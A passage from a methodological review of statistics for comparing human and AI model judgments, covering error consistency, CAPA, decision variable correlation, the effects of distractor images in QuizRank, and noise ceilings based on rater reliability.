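This limit affects how to interpret their results. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, people averaged about 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18%. Kappa cannot exceed about 0.12 at those accuracies, so the network's 0.07 was more than half the maximum. On line drawings, people averaged 87% and the networks 23%, which limits kappa to about 0.09. The researchers found a kappa close to zero there too, but it could not have been much higher.

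The networks still clearly responded to these pictures very differently from people. They named the shape only 18% of the time, while people named it 78% of the time. This gap in accuracy already shows the difference, and the low kappas add little to that evidence.

Kappa is also unreliable when observers make almost no errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is always 0 if one observer is perfect, however well or badly the other does. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If both are nearly perfect, one item can change kappa sharply. When two observers each miss 5 of 100 items, going from no shared errors to one raises kappa from −0.05 to 0.16. Xu and colleagues warn that measures of error similarity may be unreliable on tasks that systems have nearly mastered, which is a growing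 problem as models improve.

Anyone who reports kappa should therefore report both accuracies beside it. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a comparison of how people and vision-language models judge the appearance of materials, does this and also uses McNemar's test to check whether the accuracies differ. The test uses only the items that one observer got right and the other got wrong. In the worked example, the model alone was right on 14 items and the person alone on 4, a split that would be unlikely if they were equally accurate (p ≈ 0.03). People significantly outperformed the models on all four matching tasks in *AppCon-Bench*, so kappa could not have reached 1 on any of them.

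### Kappa as a rate of copying

A kappa of 0.31 is hard to interpret on its own. Klein and colleagues offer an interpretation based on copying. Suppose the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random selection of items and answers the rest independently. If the two have equal accuracy, kappa is exactly the probability of copying, so a kappa of 0.31 corresponds to a 31% chance that the model copies the person's result on any given item.

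The reason is simple. Copied items always agree, and the rest agree at the expected rate, so for a copying probability c:

observed = c + (1 − c) × expected

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by (1 − expected agreement). If one observer copied a fraction c of the other's answers and gave the rest independently, with both equally accurate, kappa would equal c. For example, if both observers are 80% correct, the expected agreement is 0.68. Copying half the answers raises agreement to 0.84, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. The copying is hypothetical, and a model can reach this kappa without having seen anyone's answers.

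When the accuracies differ, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a mismatch factor. For right-or-wrong answers, the factor is:

2h(1 − h) / (1 − expected)

Here h is the accuracy of the observer being copied. In the worked example, if the model copies the person, the factor is 0.32 / 0.26 = 1.23 and the copying probability is 0.31 / 1.23 = 0.25. The table of counts gives the same answer more directly. The model was right on 95% of the items the person got right (76 of 80) and 70% of those the person got wrong (14 of 20), a difference of 25 percentage points.

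The factor depends on who copies whom. If the person copies the model, the factor is 0.69 and the copying probability is 0.44. People are the natural reference for measuring how human-like a model is, but researchers should state which reference they chose.

If people are right half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, and the mismatch factor is 1. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing items on which people give as many right answers as wrong ones. Kappa then equals the copying probability for every model, regardless of its accuracy.

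The practical advice at the end of the paper is in tension with this earlier recommendation. It suggests aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, to keep participants motivated and avoid the problems near perfect scores. With people at 75%, a copying probability of 0.3 produces a kappa of 0.38 for a model that is 90% correct and 0.25 for one that is 60% correct. The more accurate model seems more human-like, although both copy people equally often.

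Aiming for 50% also has drawbacks. It suits only items with more than two options, because 50% is chance level on two-option items, and it does not remove the limit on kappa. If people are 50% correct and a model is 90% correct, kappa cannot exceed 0.20, because a model that copied more than a fifth of people's answers would pick up too many of their errors to be 90% correct. A reasonable compromise is to keep people's accuracy near 75% and divide each model's kappa by its mismatch factor, which can be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

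On QuizRank's correct images, people average 44% and GPT-4o averages 66%. These averages happen to be close to the 50% target. If each question about each image counted as an item, the mismatch factor would be about 0.95, so kappa would nearly equal the copying probability and could be at most about 0.58. Calculating kappa would require the individual answers.

### Using the share of people who are correct

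When several people answer each item, researchers can calculate kappa between the model and each person and then average the results, as Geirhos and colleagues did. Athreya and Malladi instead compare the model once with the whole group, using the share of people who answered each item correctly in place of individual 1s and 0s. If seven of ten people recognise a silhouette, the model's agreement on that item is 0.7 if it also recognises the silhouette and 0.3 if it doesn't. Observed agreement is the average of these scores, and expected agreement uses the group's average accuracy.

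Observed agreement is the same as the average over ten separate comparisons. Only the correction for chance differs, because individual accuracies ranged from 59% to 84%. Across all 45 models in the study, the two methods' results never differed by more than 0.013.

Athreya and Malladi also show that the gap between observed and expected agreement equals twice the covariance between the model's results and the human shares. Kappa is therefore positive only if the model tends to succeed on the items that more people solve. If the human share were 80% on every item, kappa would be 0 for every model, because no item would be harder for people than any other.

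With this version of kappa, a model can reach 1 only if people are unanimous on every item, so its kappa needs to be compared with a human figure. The average kappa between pairs of the ten participants was 0.489. The researchers also scored each participant against the other nine together, to check whether a group average is easier to match than one unpredictable person. That gave 0.487, which suggests that the group comparison gave models no advantage in this dataset.

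As a simpler human reference, Kang and colleagues record whether the participants' consensus on each item is right or wrong. They then calculate kappa between these scores and the model's. This discards the share of people who solved each item.

### Agreement on the option chosen

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that, under error consistency, two models that are always wrong agree on every item, even if they give different wrong answers. They propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) as an alternative.

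CAPA keeps the formula for kappa but changes both quantities in it. In its simplest form, observed agreement is the share of items on which both observers choose the same option. Expected agreement assumes that independent observers who are wrong choose evenly among the wrong options. For items with K options and accuracies p₁ and p₂, this gives:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (K − 1)

If the items in the worked example have four options, expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02/3, or about 0.727. If the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all six items that both missed, observed agreement is still 0.82, and CAPA is 0.34. If they chose different wrong options on all six, observed agreement falls to 0.76 and CAPA to 0.12. Error consistency is 0.31 in both cases. With only two options, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

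Goel and colleagues designed the measure to compare language models with each other. Its full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a model that splits 51–49 between two options counts as similar to one that splits 49–51, even though their final answers differ. In a comparison with people, the share of participants who chose each option could replace one model's probabilities.

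The weakest part of CAPA is its assumption, shared with the correction for guessing, that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed the same legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It notes that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, so more accurate models may prefer them. When comparing a model with a person, a better baseline would be how often other people choose the same wrong option on that item.

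When every item has the same categories, as in the 16-category task, researchers can estimate the chance baseline from the data. Xu and colleagues proposed misclassification agreement to do this. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines it as Cohen's kappa calculated on the answers to items that both observers missed. Its chance level depends on how often each observer gives each wrong answer. If both tend to say "dog" when unsure, they are expected to match on "dog" fairly often by chance, so those matches raise the score less. The measure does not show whether the two observers miss the same items, so it complements error consistency but cannot replace it. It can also depend on very few items, which would be only six in the worked example.

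A more direct approach is to count how often the model gives people's most common answer, as Athreya and Malladi do for silhouettes. This count matches accuracy except on items where the most common answer is wrong. On those items, the model scores only if it makes the same error.

### Comparing the evidence behind the answers

Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, offers a way to separate similarity from accuracy. It assumes that someone deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a dog weighs the evidence on a continuous internal scale and answers "dog" if the resulting value, called the decision variable, passes a threshold. Decision variable correlation measures how closely two observers' values correspond from image to image, regardless of where each observer sets the threshold.

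The limit on kappa shows why this could be useful. Suppose the model in the worked example missed only items that the person also missed. The model and the person could rank all the items identically by difficulty and differ only in how hard an item must be before they fail. Kappa would still be only 0.62, even though the correlation between their underlying values could be perfect.

Earlier researchers had estimated this correlation from people's answers in tasks with two choices. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, estimated it from activity inside artificial networks and in the visual areas of two monkeys' brains. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in the activity that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction was its decision variable. They corrected for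 noise by splitting the neurons or network units into halves and checking how well the halves agreed.

On 3,200 images, the correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. The average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks was 0.29, and it was lower for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image classification test.

Qian and colleagues also re-examined the line-drawing data that Geirhos and colleagues used. They found that kappa was low wherever the difference in accuracy was large, and they attribute the low consistency between people and networks at least partly to that difference. They show that kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) when two accuracies differ by d. For a difference of 10 percentage points, this limit is 0.80, but only a pair at 45% and 55% can reach it. A limit calculated from both accuracies, such as 0.62 for 80% and 90%, is therefore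 more informative.

Qian and colleagues explain the high consistency among networks differently. The networks' original outputs covered 1,000 categories, which Geirhos and colleagues reduced to 16 by averaging probabilities. Qian and colleagues found that this averaging gave the networks strong preferences for certain categories. When they replaced it with a classifier trained on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose and kappa between networks fell. Kappa can therefore depend on how researchers turn a model's output into an answer.

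Unequal accuracy probably does not fully explain the gap between networks and living observers. Decision variable correlation is designed to remove the influence of accuracy, and by this measure the networks still resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other. But the comparison involved only two monkeys, and neither was performing the classification task.

The method is hard to apply to current vision-language models because companies rarely release the internal activity of commercial models, and most studies of people record only answers. The version that uses answers alone works only for tasks with two choices. For most comparisons, kappa or agreement on the chosen option is more practical.

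### Matching the measure to the data

| Data available | Suitable measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| One right-or-wrong answer per item from the model and from each person | Error consistency with each person, averaged | Both accuracies and the maximum kappa they allow |
| One right-or-wrong answer from the model, and the share of people correct | Kappa using the human share | Kappa between people |
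| Share correct for both, from many people and many model runs | Correlation, root-mean-square difference and concordance | A parity plot |
| Chosen options that differ from item to item | CAPA | How often people choose each wrong option |
| Chosen categories from one fixed list | Error consistency and misclassification agreement | The number of items both observers missed |
| Choices between two fixed categories, or internal activity from both observers | Decision variable correlation | How the decision variable was estimated |

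## What do distractor items do to the measured agreement?

QuizRank's correlation of 0.61 is based on 160 images, 40 of which show the wrong subject. These distractors help test whether the answers depend on the picture at all. But they can also raise the correlation even if the model and people don't agree on which pictures of the right subject are most helpful.

### Three meanings of "distractor"

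In QuizRank, a distractor image replaces the correct image while the questions stay the same. If the answers depend on the image, accuracy should fall.

In the testing literature, a distractor is a wrong answer option, such as "marble" for the material of a bronze statue. Distractors determine how fine a distinction the viewer has to make.

Other researchers use "distractor" for an irrelevant extra image shown beside the right one to test whether the viewer can ignore it. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, added up to five such images to questions that could be answered from a single image. Across three small open models and five benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Five solid black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the extra images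 showed. When the prompt named the relevant image, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, so failure to find the right image doesn't fully explain the loss. To compare these results with people's, researchers would have to show people the same sets of images.

"Distractor" can also refer to irrelevant content inside a single image, as in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025).

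### What distractor images can test

In QuizRank, both GPT-4o and people scored higher on average with correct images than with distractor images. Their scores therefore depend on the picture, since viewers who could answer from the wording of the questions alone would score the same with any picture.

Ji and Adar tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the gap between group averages with the spread within groups, and a Kruskal–Wallis test, which makes a similar comparison using ranks. Both tests gave p < 0.001 for the model (F = 83.0, χ² = 53.3) and for people (F = 33.7, χ² = 30.4). The size of the gap is more informative than the p-values, at about 1.6 times the typical within-group standard deviation for the model and 1.1 times for people. Both tests treat the 160 images as independent, although the four images of each concept share a quiz. Comparing each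 distractor image with the correct images of its own concept would suit the design better.

A lower score on the wrong picture does not prove that the model reads visible features from the right one. The model could recognise a famous statue and remember that it is bronze. Its score would still fall if a researcher showed it a different statue.

An average can also hide individual questions on which a model ignores the change of subject. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test with generated images in which something else replaces the thing the question is about. The right answer is then always no, but six models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time. Researchers could look for similar cases in QuizRank by listing the questions a model answers the same way with the right and wrong pictures. Some of those answers would be correct for both pictures, since gujia and chandrakala,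 for example, are both golden-brown.

### Questions written to separate lookalikes

Ordinary questions often don't distinguish between similar subjects. For each of 89 concepts, Ji and Adar compared the picture from the English Wikipedia article with one distractor image. GPT-4o scored higher with the correct picture for 57 concepts, equally with both for 26, and higher with the distractor for 6.

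In 51 of the 89 concepts, the two scores differed by at most two questions. For these, the researchers used a language model to generate contrastive questions. The model listed the visual features unique to each subject, then wrote questions whose correct answer was a feature of the target and whose wrong options were features of the lookalike. With the new questions, the correct picture scored higher for 34 of the 51 concepts, the same for 16 and lower for 1.

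The fair baseline is the same 51 concepts' results on the ordinary questions. These concepts must include all 26 original ties and at most 6 losses, so the correct picture had already won for 19 to 25 of them. The contrastive questions therefore added 9 to 15 wins. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected these concepts for having close scores on one short quiz. A second set of ordinary questions would probably have separated some of those scores too, and testing one would show how much of the gain comes from the contrastive method.

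The method is also designed to widen the gap. GPT-4o had scored nearly the same on the gujia and chandrakala images, but with contrastive questions it scored 4 out of 4 on the gujia and 0 out of 4 on the chandrakala. All four new questions are about the pastry's shape or how the dough is folded, and two have almost the same correct answer, that it looks like an empanada. Anyone who notices that a chandrakala is round will tend to miss all four, so the four answers are closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

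Such questions push the two groups of images further apart for every viewer who can see the difference. That makes them a problem for measuring agreement, though not for an editor who wants to keep the wrong pastry out of an article.

### How mixing groups creates correlation

Suppose a test has four easy items and four hard ones. People score 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 on the easy items, and a model scores 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. On the hard items, every score is 0.6 lower. The correlation within each group is zero, but the correlation over all eight items is 0.90, entirely because both people and the model score lower on the hard items.

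Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*. They tried to predict how well each of 793 English reading questions separates stronger from weaker students. The questions came from exams at four levels, and those at the lower levels separated students better on average. Three predictors trained on the question text had rank correlations with the true values of 0.16 to 0.22 overall, but between −0.08 and 0.01 within levels. A predictor that gave every question the average for its level reached 0.27 overall.

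Giving a language model worked examples had a similar effect. With four examples, GPT-5.5's overall correlation rose from 0.13 to an average of 0.26, but its correlation within levels fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Anyone looking only at the overall correlation would conclude that the examples made the model better at judging individual questions.

### Splitting QuizRank's correlation

Ji and Adar did not report how much of QuizRank's correlation comes from the difference between correct and distractor images, but the published averages and standard deviations allow an estimate.

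Covariance, the numerator of the correlation, is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part depends on the share of images in each group and the distance between the group averages, first for people and then for the model:

0.75 × 0.25 × (0.44 − 0.26) × (0.66 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0122

The total covariance, already calculated for QuizRank's concordance, is about 0.0311, so the between-group part is about 39% of it. Rounding in the published figures could move this percentage by about 3 points either way. If the model and people had not agreed at all within either group, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.24.

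The remaining covariance, 0.0189, comes from within the groups. Dividing it by the within-group standard deviations gives the pooled within-group correlation. The within-group variance is 0.75 × 0.18² + 0.25 × 0.14² = 0.0292 for people and 0.75 × 0.23² + 0.25 × 0.19² = 0.0487 for the model, so:

0.0189 / √(0.0292 × 0.0487) ≈ 0.50

Once the difference between the two groups is removed, the correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.50. The model and people still agree moderately about images within the groups.

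The overall correlation also depends on the share of distractor images. If the correlation within each group were 0.50, the overall correlation would be 0.50 with no distractor images, 0.56 if they made up 10% of the set, and 0.65 if they made up half. Widening the gap between the groups has a stronger effect. If contrastive questions doubled that gap for both people and the model and changed nothing else, the overall correlation would be 0.76.

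### When people score at chance

The pooled correlation of 0.50 is an average over both groups, and the summaries do not give the correlation for each group. The separate correlations matter because people's average on the distractor images was close to chance.

If people were mostly guessing, differences between distractor images would be mostly noise. Two people who each guess on five questions produce average scores with a standard deviation of 0.14, the same spread that Ji and Adar report. A model cannot predict which images will get lucky guesses, so its correlation with people on these images would be near zero. All of the within-group agreement would then come from the 120 correct images, and their correlation would be about 0.61, the same as the overall figure. The distractor images would not have inflated the result, because their noise would have cancelled out the effect of the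 gap.

The scores may not be pure noise, because the number of people who saw each image is uncertain. The researchers aimed for two people per image, but 320 participants who each saw five images would have completed 1,600 quizzes, or ten per image. With ten people guessing, the standard deviation would be only 0.06, and much of the observed spread would be real.

People could also average near chance without guessing. Someone looking at a chandrakala will reliably choose "round", which counts as wrong, and "golden-brown", which counts as right. Scores on distractor images may therefore reflect how many features the lookalike shares with the target, and an accurate model would reproduce those differences. The options people chose could help show whether they were guessing, because guesses would be scattered across the options, while people who see the picture clearly would tend to choose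 the same one.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reports experiments with distorted photographs, grouping 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much they reduce human accuracy. In the most extreme group, where people were at chance, the error consistency between pairs of people was much lower than in the easier groups. We cannot expect a model to match human errors that people do not share with each other.

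### Items that everyone gets right or wrong

Any test that mixes very easy and very hard items can have the same problem, even without distractor images. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 very different image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It called 46.0% of the images trivial because every model classified them correctly, and 11.5% impossible because every model got them wrong. (The detailed results describe the same percentages as allowing one exception among the 11.) Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much about differences between models.

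Trivial and impossible images can raise the error consistency between two models even when their results on the remaining images are unrelated. Suppose both models are always right on the trivial images and always wrong on the impossible ones, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Their kappa is 0.52, because kappa corrects for each model's overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between items.

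When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa between models fell sharply, often to near zero. They rightly argue that the removal did not guarantee this, since two models could still have agreed on the remaining images. But selecting items by the models' own results does bias kappa downwards. With only two models, removing every item on which they agree would leave only disagreements. The bias should be much smaller with 11 models, and researchers could avoid it by using one set of models to select the items and another to measure agreement.

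People's sense of which images are difficult also partly matches what is difficult for image classifiers. Participants shown a trivial image beside an impossible one picked the one that was easier for the networks 81% of the time. The impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed something in an unusual way. Adding many such images to a test would probably raise kappa between models and people as well.

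Current vision-language tests also contain many items that no longer distinguish between models. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks in *MMGist*. Twelve models averaged more than 90% accuracy on 49.7% of them. Every model failed on 695 items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of these were defective, for example because the official answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. An incorrect answer key can create false agreement, because people and models that answer correctly are all marked wrong.

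Removing items has less effect on model rankings. Yuan and colleagues removed items that were too easy, defective or answerable without the image, leaving only 7,262, and the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.98). This does not guarantee that a measure of item-by-item agreement would also hardly change.

Shared difficulty is still a real form of agreement, and a designer may want to know if people and a model both struggle with small, blurry objects. To distinguish this broad similarity from a more specific one, Kang and colleagues divide items into five bands of human accuracy and shuffle each model's right and wrong results within each band. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy in every band the same, so any additional agreement in the real results must come from finer differences between items.

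Comparisons within difficulty levels can also reveal patterns that an overall average would hide. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, a newer type of image model. One type made more human-like errors under moderate distortions, and the other did under strong distortions.

### How wrong options change an item

Wrong options can make an item easier or harder even when the question and correct answer stay the same. Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, adapted a clinical test of spatial memory in which the viewer studies a landscape and then picks it out from four pictures taken from another direction. In the first version, the landmarks in the closest wrong option were typically about 7 metres from their positions in the correct landscape. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 31%. When Frey replaced only the wrong options,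 raising the distance to about 31 metres, the two models' accuracy rose to 85% and 55%, respectively. The change made no significant difference to the accuracy of any open model tested. Because wrong options do not affect every viewer equally, they can change how well a model's accuracy matches people's.

Reducing a question to two options makes it easier for both models and people. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options, model accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points, slightly more than human accuracy did. The difficulty of the two-option version also depends partly on which wrong option is kept. If a question has three wrong options and only one is tempting, a random choice keeps the tempting one a third of the time.

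The source and wording of wrong options can also affect the measured agreement. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) analyses questions with one wrong option written by an expert and two generated by a vision-language model. The expert's option drew only 22% of the errors made by 17 models, compared with the third expected if they had chosen evenly among the wrong options. Generated options may be especially tempting to models, but this result does not show whether they tempt people equally. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a model chose a long wrong option over a short correct answer in 72% of 200 examples. If people do not share this preference for long answers, such questions will lower the measured agreement for reasons unrelated to vision.

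Recording which option a model chose can help explain its error. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers about videos by type. For Gemini 3 Flash, 85% of wrong answers were options that fit common sense but did not appear in the video, which suggests that the model relied on its expectations. For InternVL3.5, only 15% were of that type, and 55% were options that neither fit common sense nor appeared in the video.

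The wrong options that models and people choose can also be compared. In the landscape test, 16 models made 1,092 errors, spread almost evenly over the nearest, middle and farthest wrong options (30%, 37% and 33%). The one human participant chose the nearest wrong option in 10 of 14 errors. This is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004) and suggests that the person remembered the layout approximately, while the models' errors had little to do with the layout. Frey would need more participants to show that people in general err this way.

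Chen and colleagues compared models' answers with those of many students on 502 reading questions. The popularity of wrong options among models correlated moderately with their popularity among students (0.32). The researchers also measured how strongly each wrong option attracted weaker rather than stronger test-takers. On this measure the correlation between models and students was only 0.09, so the models' answers were a poor guide to which students a wrong option attracts.

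### How to report a mixed set of items

Researchers should colour the groups on the parity plot and report the correlation within each group beside the overall figure, along with the group's size, averages and standard deviations. For QuizRank, separate correlations for the 120 correct images and the 40 distractor images would show whether the agreement on correct images is closer to 0.50 or 0.61.

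Researchers can calculate a pooled within-group correlation directly by subtracting the group's average from each score and correlating what remains. Subtracting each concept's average from the scores of its correct images would also remove differences in difficulty between quizzes. That version is closer to an editor's task of choosing among pictures of the same subject.

Researchers should decide on the mix of items before collecting answers, because they could otherwise raise the correlation by adding very easy or very hard ones. The best mix depends on the intended use. For a tool like QuizRank, the share of distractor images should match the share of wrong-subject pictures among the candidates that editors consider. If nobody knows that share, readers can use the group averages, standard deviations and within-group correlations to calculate the overall correlation for any mix they expect.

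## How many people, questions and model runs does each item need?

The number of people who saw each of QuizRank's correct images partly determines how closely GPT-4o could have matched human accuracy on them. A small group's accuracy includes luck, which no model can predict. Using more people per item, or more runs of the model, reduces this noise and brings the measured correlation closer to the true one. Adding items narrows the correlation's margin of error but doesn't reduce the noise in each item.

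### The error in one item's accuracy

Suppose a share p of the population would answer an item correctly, and a researcher asks n people once each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If half of all people would give a particular answer to an item, the standard error of the measured proportion is 0.35 with 2 people's answers, 0.16 with 10 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error requires four times as many people.

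A designer who wants to know what share of readers will misread one chart needs about 100 answers, and even then the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A researcher correlating accuracies over many items can use fewer people per item, provided the items differ enough in difficulty. An error of 0.16 is tolerable if the items' true accuracies range from 0.1 to 0.9, but if they all lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the error is larger than any difference between them.

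### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is the share of the measured variance that is not sampling noise. Researchers cannot calculate it directly because they never see the true accuracies, so they estimate it from how well people agree with each other.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, show the whole calculation. They collected 3,669 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how safe 494 street photographs looked, with a median of five ratings per photograph. They split each photograph's raters at random into two halves, averaged each half's ratings, and correlated the two sets of averages across photographs. Over 2,000 random splits, the average correlation was 0.356. The same steps work for accuracy, where each answer is right or wrong.

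This figure is too low for the full group, because each half contains only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If averages have reliability r, averages over k times as many people have reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.356 and k = 2, the reliability of the full averages is 0.525.

Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

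observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 between them appears as about 0.54. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities estimates the true one. Parkinson and colleagues' system correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings. Dividing by √0.525 to correct for noise in the ratings raises this to only about 0.36, so that noise explains little of the system's poor agreement with people.

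The table applies these formulas to the earlier example of items whose true human accuracies average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column gives the highest correlation to expect from a model, even one that predicts every true accuracy exactly.

| People per item | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
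| 2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

### Why noise ceilings differ between papers

The last column of the table is the noise ceiling, the square root of the reliability. Some papers use the reliability itself, which is lower.

Reliability is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of the same size. Both averages contain noise, but a perfect model's predictions don't, so they can correlate with one group's average more strongly than a second group's average would. Reliability is therefore the ceiling for the share of variance a model explains (r²), and the square root of reliability is the ceiling for r. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that brain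 researchers often confuse the two.

Using the reliability of human ratings as the ceiling, instead of its square root, can make a model look better. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly properties such as brightness apply to a word in a given sentence. In one condition, the averages of eight people had a reliability of 0.74, and language models' scores correlated with them at 0.69. The researchers correctly use √0.74 = 0.86 as the ceiling and report that the models reach 81% of it. If they had used the reliability itself, the figure would have been 93%.

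Four different figures can come from the same ten people per item. These use the same invented items as the table above:

| Comparison | Correlation | What it can tell a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the average of the other nine | 0.32 | Whether a model matches the group as well as a typical person does |
| Average of five people with the average of the other five | 0.49 | The reliability of five people's average, before the Spearman–Brown correction |
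| Average of ten people with the average of ten others | 0.66 | Whether a model matches the group as well as a second group would |
| Perfect model with the average of ten people | 0.81 | How high any model's correlation could be expected to go |

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both the correlation a typical person reaches and the correlation a perfect model would reach. Reporting both is good practice because a model can do better than a typical person and still be far below what a perfect model would reach.

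In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared people with models, including several vision-language models, on judging whether objects in a sequence of pictures matched. They used the correlation between two groups of ten participants as their ceiling, and the best models reached 64% of it. A perfect model could exceed this ceiling, so 64% overstates how much of the possible agreement the best models achieved, unless the models' own scores were also noisy. The paper gives a formula that corrects for noise in both human and model scores, but the researchers chose not to use it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look, lowers its ceiling to allow for the model's unreliability.

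*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares vision-language models with people's ratings of the emotions that pictures evoke. One model's correlation with people's average arousal ratings was 0.39, which the paper divides by a split-half figure of 0.69 to get 56%. If 0.69 is the plain correlation between halves, as the paper's description suggests, the reliability of the full averages is 0.82. The ceiling on the model's correlation is the square root of that, 0.90, and the model reaches 43% of it.

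With many raters, it hardly matters whether the ceiling is the reliability or its square root. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of word meanings with about 30 participants per word, uses a reliability of 0.924 as its ceiling for abstract words. Using the square root would raise that ceiling to 0.961.

Every ceiling also depends on what counts as noise. Maier and colleagues show that a common method sets the ceiling too low when people differ from each other in consistent ways, because it treats those differences as noise. A model could in principle predict the average of those particular people more accurately than that ceiling suggests. But if the aim is to predict a wider population, chance variation in who took part is noise, and the calculation should include it.

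### How many people do current studies use?

| Study | What people provided | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Right or wrong answers | 4 to 9 online in each viewing condition, median 6 |
| Bai and colleagues | Right or wrong answers | 20 |
| Parkinson and colleagues | Ratings | Median 5 |
| Kolling and colleagues | Ratings | 8 to 20, average 12 |
| Wan and colleagues | Ratings | About 17 |
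| *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* | Ratings | 25 |

These numbers don't transfer directly from one study to another, because a single answer can carry more or less information. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula round gives the number of people needed for a target reliability R, when one person's answers have reliability r:

R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For isolated words, Kolling and colleagues found a single-rater reliability of 0.40, so reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes about 14 raters. People agreed less about words in sentences, so reaching 0.90 there takes 25 to 29 raters. In the invented accuracy example, where one answer has a reliability of 0.16, reaching 0.90 takes 48 people.

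### How noisy are QuizRank's human scores?

Ji and Adar multiplied 40 concepts by four images and two people per image to get a target of 320 participants. But this plan requires only 320 completed quizzes, and each participant took five, so 64 people would have been enough. The 320 they recruited were enough for ten people per image instead of two.

The number of people per image affects how much of the variance in human scores is noise. On the correct images, human scores averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so their variance was 0.0324. If every quiz had five questions, two people would give ten answers per image. If each answer also had an independent 44% chance of being right, the noise variance would be 0.44 × 0.56 / 10 = 0.0246, or about 76% of the observed variance. With ten people and 50 answers, it would be about 15%.

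The reliability would therefore be about 0.24 with two people per image and 0.85 with ten, which gives noise ceilings (the highest correlations expected of a perfect model) of 0.49 and 0.92. Judging from the published summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o and people on the correct images is probably between 0.50 and 0.61. That would be at or above the ceiling with two people per image, but well below it with ten.

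Other evidence on how many people saw each image is mixed. Ji and Adar assigned concepts and images at random. If only 320 quizzes had been spread by chance over 160 images, about 22 images would have had no viewers, but all 160 have human scores. This favours ten people per image rather than two, although the survey software may have balanced the numbers. However, the spread of scores on the distractor images is what we would expect if two people had guessed on each image.

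The noise calculation also assumes that the questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. Everyone who sees an image gets the same questions, so the noise is lower if those questions differ in difficulty. If the five questions had accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would still be 0.44, but the noise would be 38% lower. With two people, noise would then make up 47% of the observed variance instead of 76%.

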